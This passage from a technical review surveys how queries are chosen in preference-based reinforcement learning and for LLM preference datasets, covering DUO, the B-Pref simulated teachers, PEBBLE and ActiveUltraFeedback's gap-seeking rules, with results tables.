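The software in the dissertation discarded old clips each round, so its questions were always about recent behaviour. Many newer methods store everything the agent has done in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, so they need less simulation. If they also draw their questions from this buffer, many questions are about things the agent no longer does.

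Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that supposedly informative questions often do little better than random ones because they have little bearing on what the agent currently does. They trained an agent to cross a square area and recorded which clips each selection rule chose. Choosing by disagreement usually picked clips from places the current agent rarely visited. Answers about those clips could improve the reward model overall without helping the agent with its next decisions.

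Their solution picks random pairs from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten, and trains a single reward model without measuring uncertainty. On six simulated locomotion tasks, with the same number of labels, it clearly outperformed two established methods that choose by ensemble disagreement. Drawing even 20% of the pairs from the whole buffer reduced its performance. However, part of the gain came from training the agent more often on recent experience and cutting each labelled pair into many shorter ones.

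Hu and colleagues point out that the problem doesn't arise in methods that train only on current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues drew their pairs from the agent's latest behaviour, so the problem can't explain their 2017 result.

Recent clips are not always necessary either. Adikari and colleagues had their agents explore as many different situations as possible, then drew random pairs from that early experience. This is a direct way to meet Clarke's second condition, since varied behaviour gives the labeller more to compare. Kaufmann and colleagues view uncertainty more favourably than Hu and colleagues do, writing in their survey that rules based on it often seem to outperform random selection.

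### Combining relevance, uncertainty and variety

In 2025, Feng, Jiang and colleagues published *DUO*, a method that combines these ideas and chooses questions in three stages. DUO stands for "diverse, uncertain, on-policy".

The first stage looks for trajectories that the current agent might still produce. For each stored trajectory *τ*, the software adds up the log-probabilities that the current policy *π* assigns to the actions in it:

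$$O(\tau)=\sum_t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

It never draws a trajectory with a below-average score, and it is twice as likely to draw a trajectory that scores two standard deviations above average as one that scores one standard deviation above. It keeps an old trajectory if the agent would still behave that way, whereas Hu and colleagues' method discards trajectories because of their age. The software then cuts the selected trajectories into clips and pairs the clips at random.

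In the second stage, the software drops every pair for which all three reward networks favour the same clip. It ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest prediction. A pair with predictions of 90%, 50% and 10% scores 80 points, and one with three predictions of 50% scores zero.

The third stage removes similar pairs. For each pair, the software calculates the difference in predicted reward at every step, groups pairs with similar patterns, and keeps one from each group. Feng and colleagues compare predicted rewards instead of the robot's movements because a robot can fail in many ways that look different but are equally bad, and asking about all of them would waste labels.

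They compared the method with five others, including Hu and colleagues', on seven simulated tasks. A program answered the questions, and each result is the average of five runs.

| Task | Maximum number of queries | Result for the three-stage method |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot walking | 200 | Best |
| Cheetah running | 200 | Slightly behind Hu and colleagues' method |
| Four-legged robot walking | 1,000 | Best, by a wide margin |
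| Sweeping an object into place | 10,000 | Best |
| Opening a drawer | 4,000 | Best |
| Opening a door | 4,000 or 5,000 | Similar final success, but faster learning |
| Opening a window | 400 | Best |

For the door task, Feng and colleagues give the query limit as 4,000 in one place and 5,000 in another. Their method used about 2,760 queries, and the other methods used almost all the queries they were allowed.

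Because the number of groups varies, the software often asks fewer questions per session and spreads them over more of the training. That alone could give it an advantage, since Christiano and colleagues had already found that labels collected throughout training are more useful than labels collected at the start. To test this, Feng and colleagues spread out the other methods' questions on the four-legged robot. The other methods improved, but the three-stage method still did best. Removing any one of its stages made it worse.

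This is better evidence for choosing queries by uncertainty than the 2017 study provided, though it also shows that uncertainty is not enough without the other two stages. Hu and colleagues' method, which picks recent pairs at random, was the closest to a random baseline. It performed best on one task, but it also trains the agent differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

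The label counts are still high for a person. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, answering 10,000 queries would take 8 to 14 hours.

Feng and colleagues also tried their method with one human user, who already knew the task and wanted a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The user answered 150 questions for their method and 150 for PEBBLE, the older system it builds on. In ten trials afterward, the robot trained with the new method waved its leg every time, while the one trained with PEBBLE could barely stand up.

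## Query selection with simulated labellers who make mistakes

In most of the experiments described so far, a program answered every query correctly. People make mistakes, but testing every selection rule on real people would be slow and expensive. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) offered a compromise, a benchmark whose simulated teachers make mistakes.

### Six simulated teachers

Each teacher is a program with access to the task's true reward, which the agent never sees. It handles a pair of clips in four steps:

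1. If even the better clip earns less than a set amount, it skips the query.
2. If the two clips' total rewards are nearly equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise, it picks clip A with the probability given below.
4. It then reverses its choice with probability *ε*.

The probability in the third step is a version of the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\beta S_A}}{e^{\beta S_A}+e^{\beta S_B}},\qquad S_A=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t^A$$

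*H* is the number of steps in the clip and *r*<sub>t</sub> is the true reward at step *t*. The constant *β* sets how consistent the teacher is. When *β* is zero, the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, and as *β* grows, the probability that it picks the clip with the higher score approaches 1. If *γ* is less than 1, later steps count for more than earlier ones.

Five of the teachers differ from the perfect one in a single respect:

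| Teacher | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with more reward | *β* infinite, *γ* = 1, *ε* = 0 |
| Noisy | Often misjudges close pairs, rarely clear ones | *β* = 1 |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | *ε* = 0.1 |
| Skipping | Rejects pairs in which neither clip is good | Minimum reward |
| Tie-declaring | Calls close pairs equal | Minimum difference |
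| Short-sighted | Judges mainly by the end of the clip | *γ* = 0.9 |

The noisy teacher is wrong 27% of the time when two clips differ by 1 point of reward, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. The mistaken teacher is wrong 10% of the time even when the answer is obvious. The short-sighted teacher gives more than half of the weight to the last seven steps of a 50-step clip.

The thresholds for skips and ties are 10% of the agent's current average reward per clip, so they rise as the agent improves. For example, if the agent receives 600 points in 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip averages 30 points, and the teacher calls a tie when two clips differ by less than 3 points.

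### PEBBLE

Most of the benchmark's results come from agents trained with PEBBLE, an algorithm that Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) had introduced earlier that year. It changes the 2017 method in two main ways.

For the first 10,000 steps, before anyone answers a query, PEBBLE rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the states already visited. An agent that moves at random does little worth comparing, but this exploration allows the first queries to show a variety of behaviour.

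Second, PEBBLE reuses old experience from a replay buffer. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates them all after each update. On a four-legged robot called Quadruped, with 1,400 queries, this relabelling greatly improved performance, and exploration improved it further.

With 1,400 answers from a perfect teacher, PEBBLE performed as well on three walking and running robots as agents trained on the true reward. A new implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match agents trained on the true reward with its own learning algorithm, even with 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip with 50 answers from the researchers themselves, while Christiano and colleagues used 900 in 2017.

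### Four selection rules

Lee and colleagues used the benchmark to compare four ways of choosing queries from the stored experience:

- Uniform selection draws pairs at random.
- Disagreement selection, which Christiano and colleagues introduced, picks the pairs on which three reward networks' predictions vary most.
- Entropy selection picks the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50%.
- Coverage selection picks pairs that differ from each other. It joins the robot's states in both clips into one long list of numbers, treats each list as a point in space, and chooses points so that no candidate is far from a chosen one.

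They also tried two hybrids, which made a shortlist by disagreement or entropy and then applied the coverage rule to it.

The comparison used only Quadruped, with ten runs of each version and budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries spread over ten sessions. Disagreement and entropy did best. Coverage took longer to compute than uniform selection and did no better, possibly because it measures differences in the robot's movements whether or not they affect the reward. Feng and colleagues later avoided this problem by comparing predicted rewards.

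In the earlier PEBBLE experiments, which used a perfect teacher, Lee and colleagues also found that selecting queries by disagreement or entropy beat uniform selection on Quadruped. They found no extra gain on two simpler robots, the two-legged Walker and the Cheetah. This fits Clarke's finding that selection helped on a harder task but not on easier ones.

The timing of the queries made little difference in the benchmark. With the same total budget, asking twice or half as many at the start brought no large gain on most tasks.

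### The cost of wrong labels

In the benchmark's four tasks, agents make Walker or Quadruped walk, or use a robot arm to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. Agents generally learned well from the perfect, skipping and tie-declaring teachers, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) repeated these tests and published the figures in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. Each number below is the true reward a PEBBLE agent earned, as a fraction of what an agent trained on the true reward earned. It is an average over all of training, so slow learning lowers it. All the agents used disagreement selection, and each figure is the mean of ten runs.

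| Task | Queries | Perfect | Skipping | Tie-declaring | Short-sighted | Noisy | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Quadruped | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
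| Button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Button | 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Sweeping | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Sweeping | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations from 0.12 to 0.28, so small differences in the table mean little. The skipping teacher differs from the original because it discards 10% of queries at random.

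Even so, the mistaken teacher's errors clearly increased the number of labels needed. On Walker, 1,000 of its labels worked about as well as 500 perfect ones, and on the sweeping task 20,000 worked about as well as 10,000. Information theory predicts an increase of roughly this size, because a yes-or-no answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits instead of 1, so about 1.9 times as many answers are needed. The increase was larger on Quadruped, where 2,000 of the mistaken teacher's labels did no better than 500 perfect ones.

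Disagreement selection can't be the only reason for the damage on Quadruped. Metcalf and colleagues also tested the updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, with the same selection rule and 2,000 queries. Its score fell from 1.1 with the perfect teacher to 0.89 with the one that made mistakes, while PEBBLE's fell from 0.94 to 0.55.

As a simple defence against wrong labels, Lee and colleagues trained the reward model to predict each labelled preference with 95% probability instead of 100%, so that each label would influence it slightly less. With 500 queries on Walker from a simulated teacher that made mistakes, the gain was marginal.

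It is less clear whether wrong labels change which selection rule is best. Lee and colleagues give one overall ranking of the rules for Quadruped and describe no reversal with fallible teachers. But an overall ranking would not show whether a rule's advantage was smaller with some teachers than with others, and Lee and colleagues did not compare the rules on the other three tasks.

### How uncertainty leads to hard questions

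Entropy selection steers labellers towards near-ties, which are the pairs the noisy teacher is most likely to misjudge.

Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of pairs with reward differences of 0.2, 1, 3 and 6. The noisy teacher misjudges 45%, 27%, 5% and 0.2% of them respectively. With random selection, 19% of the labels would be wrong. Entropy selection with an accurate reward model would pick only the pairs with a difference of 0.2, so 45% of the labels would be wrong.

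Selecting queries by disagreement can also pick near-ties. If three networks predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that the teacher prefers the first of two equally good clips, the pair looks highly informative, but a noisy teacher will choose between them at random.

The benchmark provides evidence of this. With 2,000 queries on Quadruped, the tie-declaring teacher called more ties under disagreement or entropy selection than under the other rules. The agents trained on those pairs still performed better, and Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain pairs are very informative even when the answer is a tie.

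A tie can be a useful answer. In the example above, it shows that the networks predicting 90% and 10% are both wrong, whereas a forced choice would support one of them. Uncertainty-based selection may therefore work better with labellers who can declare a tie than with labellers who have to pick a winner. On Quadruped, 2,000 labels from the tie-declaring teacher produced a score of 1.1, compared with 0.56 from the noisy teacher, although the tie-declaring teacher also made no errors on the remaining pairs.

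The mistaken teacher has an error rate of 10% whichever pairs the software selects. But an error can do more harm on a pair the reward models disagree about, because it favours the models that were wrong. If all the models agree about a pair, a wrong answer doesn't favour any of them over the others. Later queries can correct an error, but they use up part of the query budget.

Avoiding close pairs altogether makes answers more reliable but leaves the person's exact trade-off unknown. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that recovering someone's preferences exactly requires decisions arbitrarily close to the point where they would switch from one option to the other. These are probably also the hardest decisions to make.

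Several newer methods accept this drawback and favour clearer pairs. *SENIOR* (2025) selects clips with visibly different motion, so that people can compare them easily. *CLARIFY* represents each clip as a point in space and uses existing labels to estimate how far apart two clips usually are when labellers can tell which is better. It then selects more pairs at those distances for labelling.

The rule in *UBP2* adds the average prediction to the spread, which can give too much weight to clarity. A pair for which three networks predict 90%, 50% and 10% scores 0.83, while a pair for which they predict 97%, 95% and 93% scores 0.97. The rule therefore ranks the second pair higher, although the networks already agree on the answer.

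### Later use of the rules

Some later work used disagreement by default. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, chose it because it "reliably resulted in highest performing policies" compared with the benchmark's other rules. The 2024 paper gives the same reason. Since both used disagreement in every experiment, their results don't test that claim, and the benchmark compared the rules on only one robot.

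Their main contribution was a reward model that learns from the labels and also learns to predict what happens after each action, using all of the agent's experience. With 2,000 labels from the noisy teacher on Quadruped, the better of two versions raised PEBBLE's score from 0.56 to 1.0. With the mistaken teacher, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.70. The selection rule and the number of labels were the same, so much of the loss from wrong labels could be recovered without choosing different questions.

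The July 2026 test by Adikari and colleagues, in which entropy selection brought only a modest gain, lines up with the earlier comparisons as follows:

| Experiment | Robot | Runs | Uncertainty-based selection compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues | Quadruped | 10 | Better |
| PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues | Walker and Cheetah | 10 on each | No extra gain |
| B-Pref, Lee and colleagues | Quadruped | 10 | Better |
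| LEMUR, Adikari and colleagues | Cheetah with two objectives | 5 | Modestly better |

The 2026 result is fairly consistent with the earlier ones because it comes from a cheetah-like robot rather than the kind of four-legged walker that had benefited most. It is weak evidence against query selection on harder tasks.

Clip length mattered more than query selection in Adikari and colleagues' tests, and longer clips had also been more useful than single steps in the PEBBLE experiments. But comparing clip length with selection in this way is somewhat unfair to selection, because longer clips give the labeller more behaviour to watch and choosing better pairs does not. With 300 queries, the labeller sees 30,000 steps of behaviour in 50-step clips but only 600 in single steps. A fairer test would keep the total viewing time the same.

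In a separate test, Adikari and colleagues reversed up to 15% of the labels, and their agents still performed reasonably well. Those agents used random selection, so the test doesn't show whether the errors would have harmed entropy selection more. An experiment that varied both the selection rule and the error rate on several robots would test this more directly than any of these studies.

### The limits of simulated teachers

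Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated teachers may not model people exactly. Each teacher has only one flaw, whereas one person might be short-sighted, miss small differences and occasionally press the wrong key. The benchmark allows these flaws to be combined, but studies of people would be needed to find the right settings.

The noisy teacher's error rate also depends on the units of the reward, so the same *β* can simulate a more error-prone person on one task than on another. If a designer multiplied every reward by ten, the teacher would almost never misjudge a pair that it now judges correctly 73% of the time. This may help explain why the noisy teacher was as good as the perfect one for 20,000 queries on the button task but much worse on Quadruped.

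The noisy and mistaken teachers' errors are also independent. Each time the software repeats a question, it has a new chance of getting the correct answer, so enough labels will reveal the truth. But a person who misunderstands the task or can't see something from the camera's angle may give the same wrong answer every time. More labels would then make the reward model more confident in that wrong answer.

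A simulated labeller doesn't get tired or need longer for a difficult pair. Counting its answers therefore misses a likely drawback of uncertainty-based selection, that people may spend extra time on close calls. It also can't show whether people would lose concentration after a long series of close calls.

A simulated teacher can only be as good as the reward function it uses. In the PEBBLE experiments, agents trained on Walker's hand-written reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. Even a simulated teacher that made no mistakes would have favoured this gait, because its answers come from the same reward. The researchers used 200 answers of their own to teach the robot to walk on both legs.

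## Choosing response pairs to build a preference dataset for language models

Developers of language models usually collect thousands of labels in batches, each comparing two responses to the same prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the labelled pairs of responses, whereas labels on robot clips only adjusted a reward model. A pair that reveals a lot about people's preferences may therefore still be a poor example to train on.

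In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of choosing response pairs. They tested each resulting dataset by training a language model and a reward model on it.

### Five steps for each batch of prompts

Their main set of prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 requests. The software handled 64 prompts at a time:

1. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families answer each prompt. The smallest has 0.5 billion parameters and the largest 671 billion.
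2. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimates the reward of each response. The networks share the features of an existing reward model, which stays fixed.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. An AI judge, Qwen 3 235B, scores both responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average becomes the preferred one.
5. The ensemble trains on the labels collected so far, and the software moves on to the next batch.

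The judge outputs a single digit from 1 to 5 for each score, but the software uses the average of the five digits, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Averaging helps separate good responses, which the judge tends to give a 5. In a test, 14.7% of pairs tied when scored by the output digits alone, and averaging removed the ties.

In the second step, the ensemble's average prediction is the estimated reward *r*, and the standard deviation *s* of its predictions measures the uncertainty. These give each response an optimistic and a pessimistic reward:

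$$r_{\text{high}}=r+cs,\qquad r_{\text{low}}=r-cs$$

The constant *c* was 1 or 2, depending on the rule. Putting these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the highest and lowest plausible chance that response *j* beats response *k*:

$$p_{\text{high}}(j\succ k)=\sigma\big(r_{\text{high}}(j)-r_{\text{low}}(k)\big),\qquad p_{\text{low}}(j\succ k)=\sigma\big(r_{\text{low}}(j)-r_{\text{high}}(k)\big)$$

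### The selection rules

Suppose the models have produced five responses to a prompt, with these invented estimates:

| Response | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 2 to 3 |
| C | 0 | −2 to 2 |
| D | −1 | −3 to 1 |
| E | −3 | −3.5 to −2.5 |

Random selection could pick any two. The other rules look for uncertainty, for the best response, or for a large gap in quality.

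InfoMax seeks uncertainty. It picks the pair with the widest range of plausible answers:

$$\max_{j,k}\;\big[p_{\text{high}}(j\succ k)-p_{\text{low}}(j\succ k)\big]$$

Here it picks C and D, because the chance that C wins could be anywhere from 5% to 99%.

Double Thompson sampling (DTS) seeks the best response. For each response, the software draws a random reward from its plausible range, and the response with the highest draw becomes the first of the pair. It then draws again until a different response comes out on top:

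$$j=\arg\max_i \tilde r_i,\qquad k=\arg\max_i \tilde r'_i$$

The two sets of draws are *r̃* and *r̃*′. In the example, only A or B can rank first, so the labeller almost always compares those two.

MaxMinLCB also looks for the best response, but without random draws. It first picks the response with the best worst-case chance against its toughest rival, and then picks that rival:

$$j=\arg\max_i\min_{k\neq i}p_{\text{low}}(i\succ k),\qquad k=\arg\min_{i\neq j}p_{\text{low}}(j\succ i)$$

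A's worst-case chance against B is 38%, while B's against A is 18%, so the rule picks A and then B.

Melikidze and colleagues introduced two rules that seek a gap. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest response from one set of random draws and the lowest from another:

$$j=\arg\max_i \tilde r_i,\qquad k=\arg\min_i \tilde r'_i$$

It would pick A and E about 85% of the time, and otherwise usually B and E. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic chance of a win:

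$$\max_{j,k}\;p_{\text{high}}(j\succ k)$$

This amounts to pairing the response with the highest optimistic reward and the one with the lowest pessimistic reward, again A and E.

Comparing A and E yields little Fisher information. The estimated chance that A wins is 99.8%, so *p*(1 − *p*) is only 0.0025, compared with 0.235 for A and B. The reason to choose such a pair is that a language model can learn from seeing the two responses side by side.

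### Learning from the gap

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) give that reason in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that a model can improve by training on the difference in quality between the two responses (the "delta"), even if it could already have written something as good as the preferred response.

They first tested this by counting bold section headings in the responses of a small Llama model, which initially averaged 5.9 per response. When they trained it to imitate responses with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to make it prefer three headings to two, the model learned to favor more headings and went far beyond both examples. The average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, while training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed the original average.

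They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on responses from much smaller models. Every preferred response came from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected one from a version half that size, so nobody had to label the pairs. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 reached with the original Tülu 3 data, which used responses from much stronger models and about $10,000 of labels from GPT-4o.

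Geng and colleagues also analysed a simple classifier that learns from two teachers. If one teacher is more accurate than the other, moving the student towards the first and away from the second takes it partly in the right direction, even though each teacher's answers alone may pull it in a wrong one. When there are many dimensions, most of the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, so a moderate amount of training improves the student with high probability.

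The hypothesis doesn't hold for every gap in quality. When Geng and colleagues paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions, training on these pairs made the 8-billion-parameter model worse. The larger model's responses were better, but even the rejected ones were much better than the 8-billion-parameter model could produce. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour.

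### Results of the comparison

Melikidze and colleagues used each finished dataset to train a new language model with DPO and a separate new reward model, both starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They tested the language model on school mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness, and AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model identifies better responses.

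The starting model scored 50.6 out of 100 on average across the four language-model tests (the "downstream" score) and 29.0 on RewardBench 2. The last two columns show how many points each dataset added. The judge's scores are out of 5.

| Selection rule | Judge's average score, preferred | Judge's average score, rejected | Downstream gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
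| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

In downstream tests, the two gap-seeking rules produced more than twice the gain of random selection, while the uncertainty-seeking and best-response rules did worse than random. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the difference, because its scores vary more than those on the other tests. Without it, the two gap-seeking rules still lead, with average gains of 8.3 points for DRTS and 6.7 for DeltaUCB, compared with 3.6 for random selection.

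The gap-seeking rules also needed far fewer labels. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection or any of the bandit rules (InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB). Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs selected by these gap-seeking rules to match those trained on the complete dataset without active selection.

The downstream result held up when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, with average gains of 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB. The reward-model result held up less well, with average gains on RewardBench 2 of 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as random selection's 27.8 in the main comparison. One possible reason is that the main comparison used separate settings for each purpose, chosen for their benchmark performance. So there is good evidence that seeking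 a gap helps DPO, but only weak evidence that it trains a better reward model than random pairs.

### Why the search for the best response produced poor training data

DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, in which software repeatedly compares two options to find the best one. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, give the usual measure of success, which is regret. Each comparison of *j* and *k* adds

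$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(P(\text{best}\succ j)-\tfrac12\big)+\big(P(\text{best}\succ k)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

In the example above, comparing A with B adds 0.06 to the regret and comparing A with E adds 0.25, so a rule that minimises regret avoids E. Regret is zero only when the software compares the best option with itself, which provides no information. Wu and Liu (2016) introduced the method in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* and proved that its total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

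Minimizing regret makes sense for a search engine, which has to show its users good results while it learns. It makes less sense for building a preference dataset, because a labeller loses nothing by reading a bad response, and training the language model may require that response as an example of what to avoid.

The two best-response rules, DTS and MaxMinLCB, selected high-scoring responses, as intended. The rejected responses in DTS pairs averaged 4.58, higher than the 4.52 average for preferred responses in random pairs. But the average gap between preferred and rejected responses was only 0.27 for DTS and 0.18 for MaxMinLCB, compared with 0.96 for random pairs and 2.78 for DRTS. The DPO model therefore had little difference to learn from, and training it to move away from responses that scored above 4.5 could do harm.

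A small gap also makes labelling errors more likely. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, a 2025 study of instructions with many requirements, models trained on 5,000 pairs with large score gaps did better than those trained on 5,000 with small gaps. The researchers attributed the difference to the AI judge sometimes scoring a response wrongly, since a small error is unlikely to reverse the order of a pair with a large gap.

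InfoMax failed for a different reason. The large, recent models nearly always scored well, so the ensemble was confident about them. Small, older models often failed but sometimes wrote a good response, and InfoMax kept choosing them because they were unpredictable. Its preferred responses averaged only 3.67, and the average gap was 0.51.

The gain from DRTS also depends on which responses it can choose from. When Melikidze and colleagues let it choose only among responses from the 15 largest models, its downstream gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7, because a gap-seeking rule can't do much if all the candidates are good. The gain was 7.3 points with the 15 smallest models and 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest.

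### What a reward model needs

A reward model has to rank responses of every quality, so it benefits from training on varied pairs. Thirty models can form 435 pairings, and random selection draws on all of them. DTS and MaxMinLCB mostly selected pairs of excellent responses, so the reward model learned little about ordinary or bad ones.

DeltaQwen, a baseline based on Geng and colleagues' method, provides the clearest evidence that variety matters. It always treats the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one, so it needs no labels. Its downstream gain of 13.7 points was the highest of all nine methods, but its gain on RewardBench 2 was only 10.0, by far the lowest. A reward model trained only on these two models' responses may learn to recognise their styles instead of what makes a response good. Melikidze and colleagues likewise attribute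 the poor result to a lack of diversity.

DeltaQwen is also the strongest argument against paying for labels at all. It did better downstream than both gap-seeking rules on all four sets of prompts in the study, although much of its lead came from AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues had found something similar when they used GPT-4o to relabel pairs they had labelled by model size. GPT-4o's labels matched 80.5% of the originals, and training on them gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. If a pair has an obvious winner, the label adds little. Labels are more useful where model size is a poor guide to quality, or where developers also want a reward model.

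### Other training methods

The advantage of gap-seeking pairs was much smaller with two alternatives to DPO. IPO trains a model to maximise its win rate against a fixed model, while SimPO uses a reward margin adjusted for the length of the response. These are the downstream gains with the full datasets:

| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 |
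| DTS | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 |
| DeltaQwen | 13.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 |

With SimPO, DRTS beat random selection by only 1.5 points, about one standard deviation between training runs. Random pairs with SimPO also beat DRTS pairs with DPO, so changing the training method helped more than changing the selection rule. The gap-seeking rules still helped when labels were scarce, because they got close to their best performance with far fewer pairs. DeltaQwen lost its lead, and InfoMax with IPO reduced the model's mathematics score almost to zero.

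### How large the gap should be

A larger gap is better only up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and found that performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. That figure isn't a general threshold, because random pairs in Melikidze and colleagues' study had an average gap of 0.96 and still did much worse than DRTS pairs. The two averages aren't directly comparable, though, because Geng and colleagues let the smaller model win some pairs, which lowers their average gap.

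Pairs with the largest score gap may be worse than pairs with a slightly smaller one. Melikidze and colleagues' MaxMin baseline used a judge to score all 30 responses and paired the best with the worst. Its average score gap was 3.32, the largest in the study, but its downstream gain of 11.1 points was slightly below that of DRTS, which needed only two scored responses per prompt.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly. They generated 200 responses to each prompt with the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a response two standard deviations above the average score with one two standard deviations below it gave a win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2. Pairing the best response with the worst gave a win rate about three points lower, and pairing two good responses, one and two standard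 deviations above the average, gave only 34.6%. The best-and-worst pairs had the lowest training loss, which suggests that they were too easy and the model overfitted. Xiao and colleagues recommend using the worst of five random responses in place of the one two standard deviations below average, because this takes less compute.

Differences in quality between responses can also help to reduce an existing dataset. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge rate the reasoning in solutions to maths problems, then trained a model on the pairs whose ratings differed most. Training on 5,000 of these pairs worked as well as or better than training on all 16,500. The most reliable criterion was whether each step followed from the one before. This method reduces the amount of training but not the labelling, because the judge has to rate every pair first.

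*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues the opposite, that pairs with small gaps are more valuable because they change the model more during training. The disagreement is partly about what "gap" means. In that method, it is how much higher the DPO model's implicit reward is for the preferred response than for the rejected one. At a gap of 3, the DPO update has only about a tenth of the weight it would have with no gap. A pair could satisfy both criteria if a judge sees a large difference between the responses but the model hasn't yet learned to distinguish them.

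### Where uncertainty and best-response rules do work

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used DTS to train a reward model that then picked the best of 100 responses from a small language model. DTS needed about 3,000 queries to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000. The setting suited DTS because the reward model had to distinguish between the top candidates, which are the responses DTS compares, and the language model never trained on the pairs. A version of InfoMax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting responses that were already known to be poor.

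Two years later, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, got a large gain from choosing pairs by uncertainty. They generated 16 responses to each prompt and collected a preference label for the pair on which 100 reward predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model matched one trained on 200,000 labels by the standard method, which collects all the labels before training the language model.

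This doesn't contradict the poor results for InfoMax, because the language model didn't train only on the uncertain pairs that were labeled to train the reward model. After each batch of labels, the software used the updated reward model to find the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, and also trained the language model on those pairs, which had a large gap in score, without another label.

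Part of the tenfold saving came from updating the language model throughout, since random pairs also did much better with continuous updates than with the standard method. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated all the human choices and also judged the results. At least one other test of training on a model's own current answers found no benefit from choosing the pairs.

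### The costs that remain

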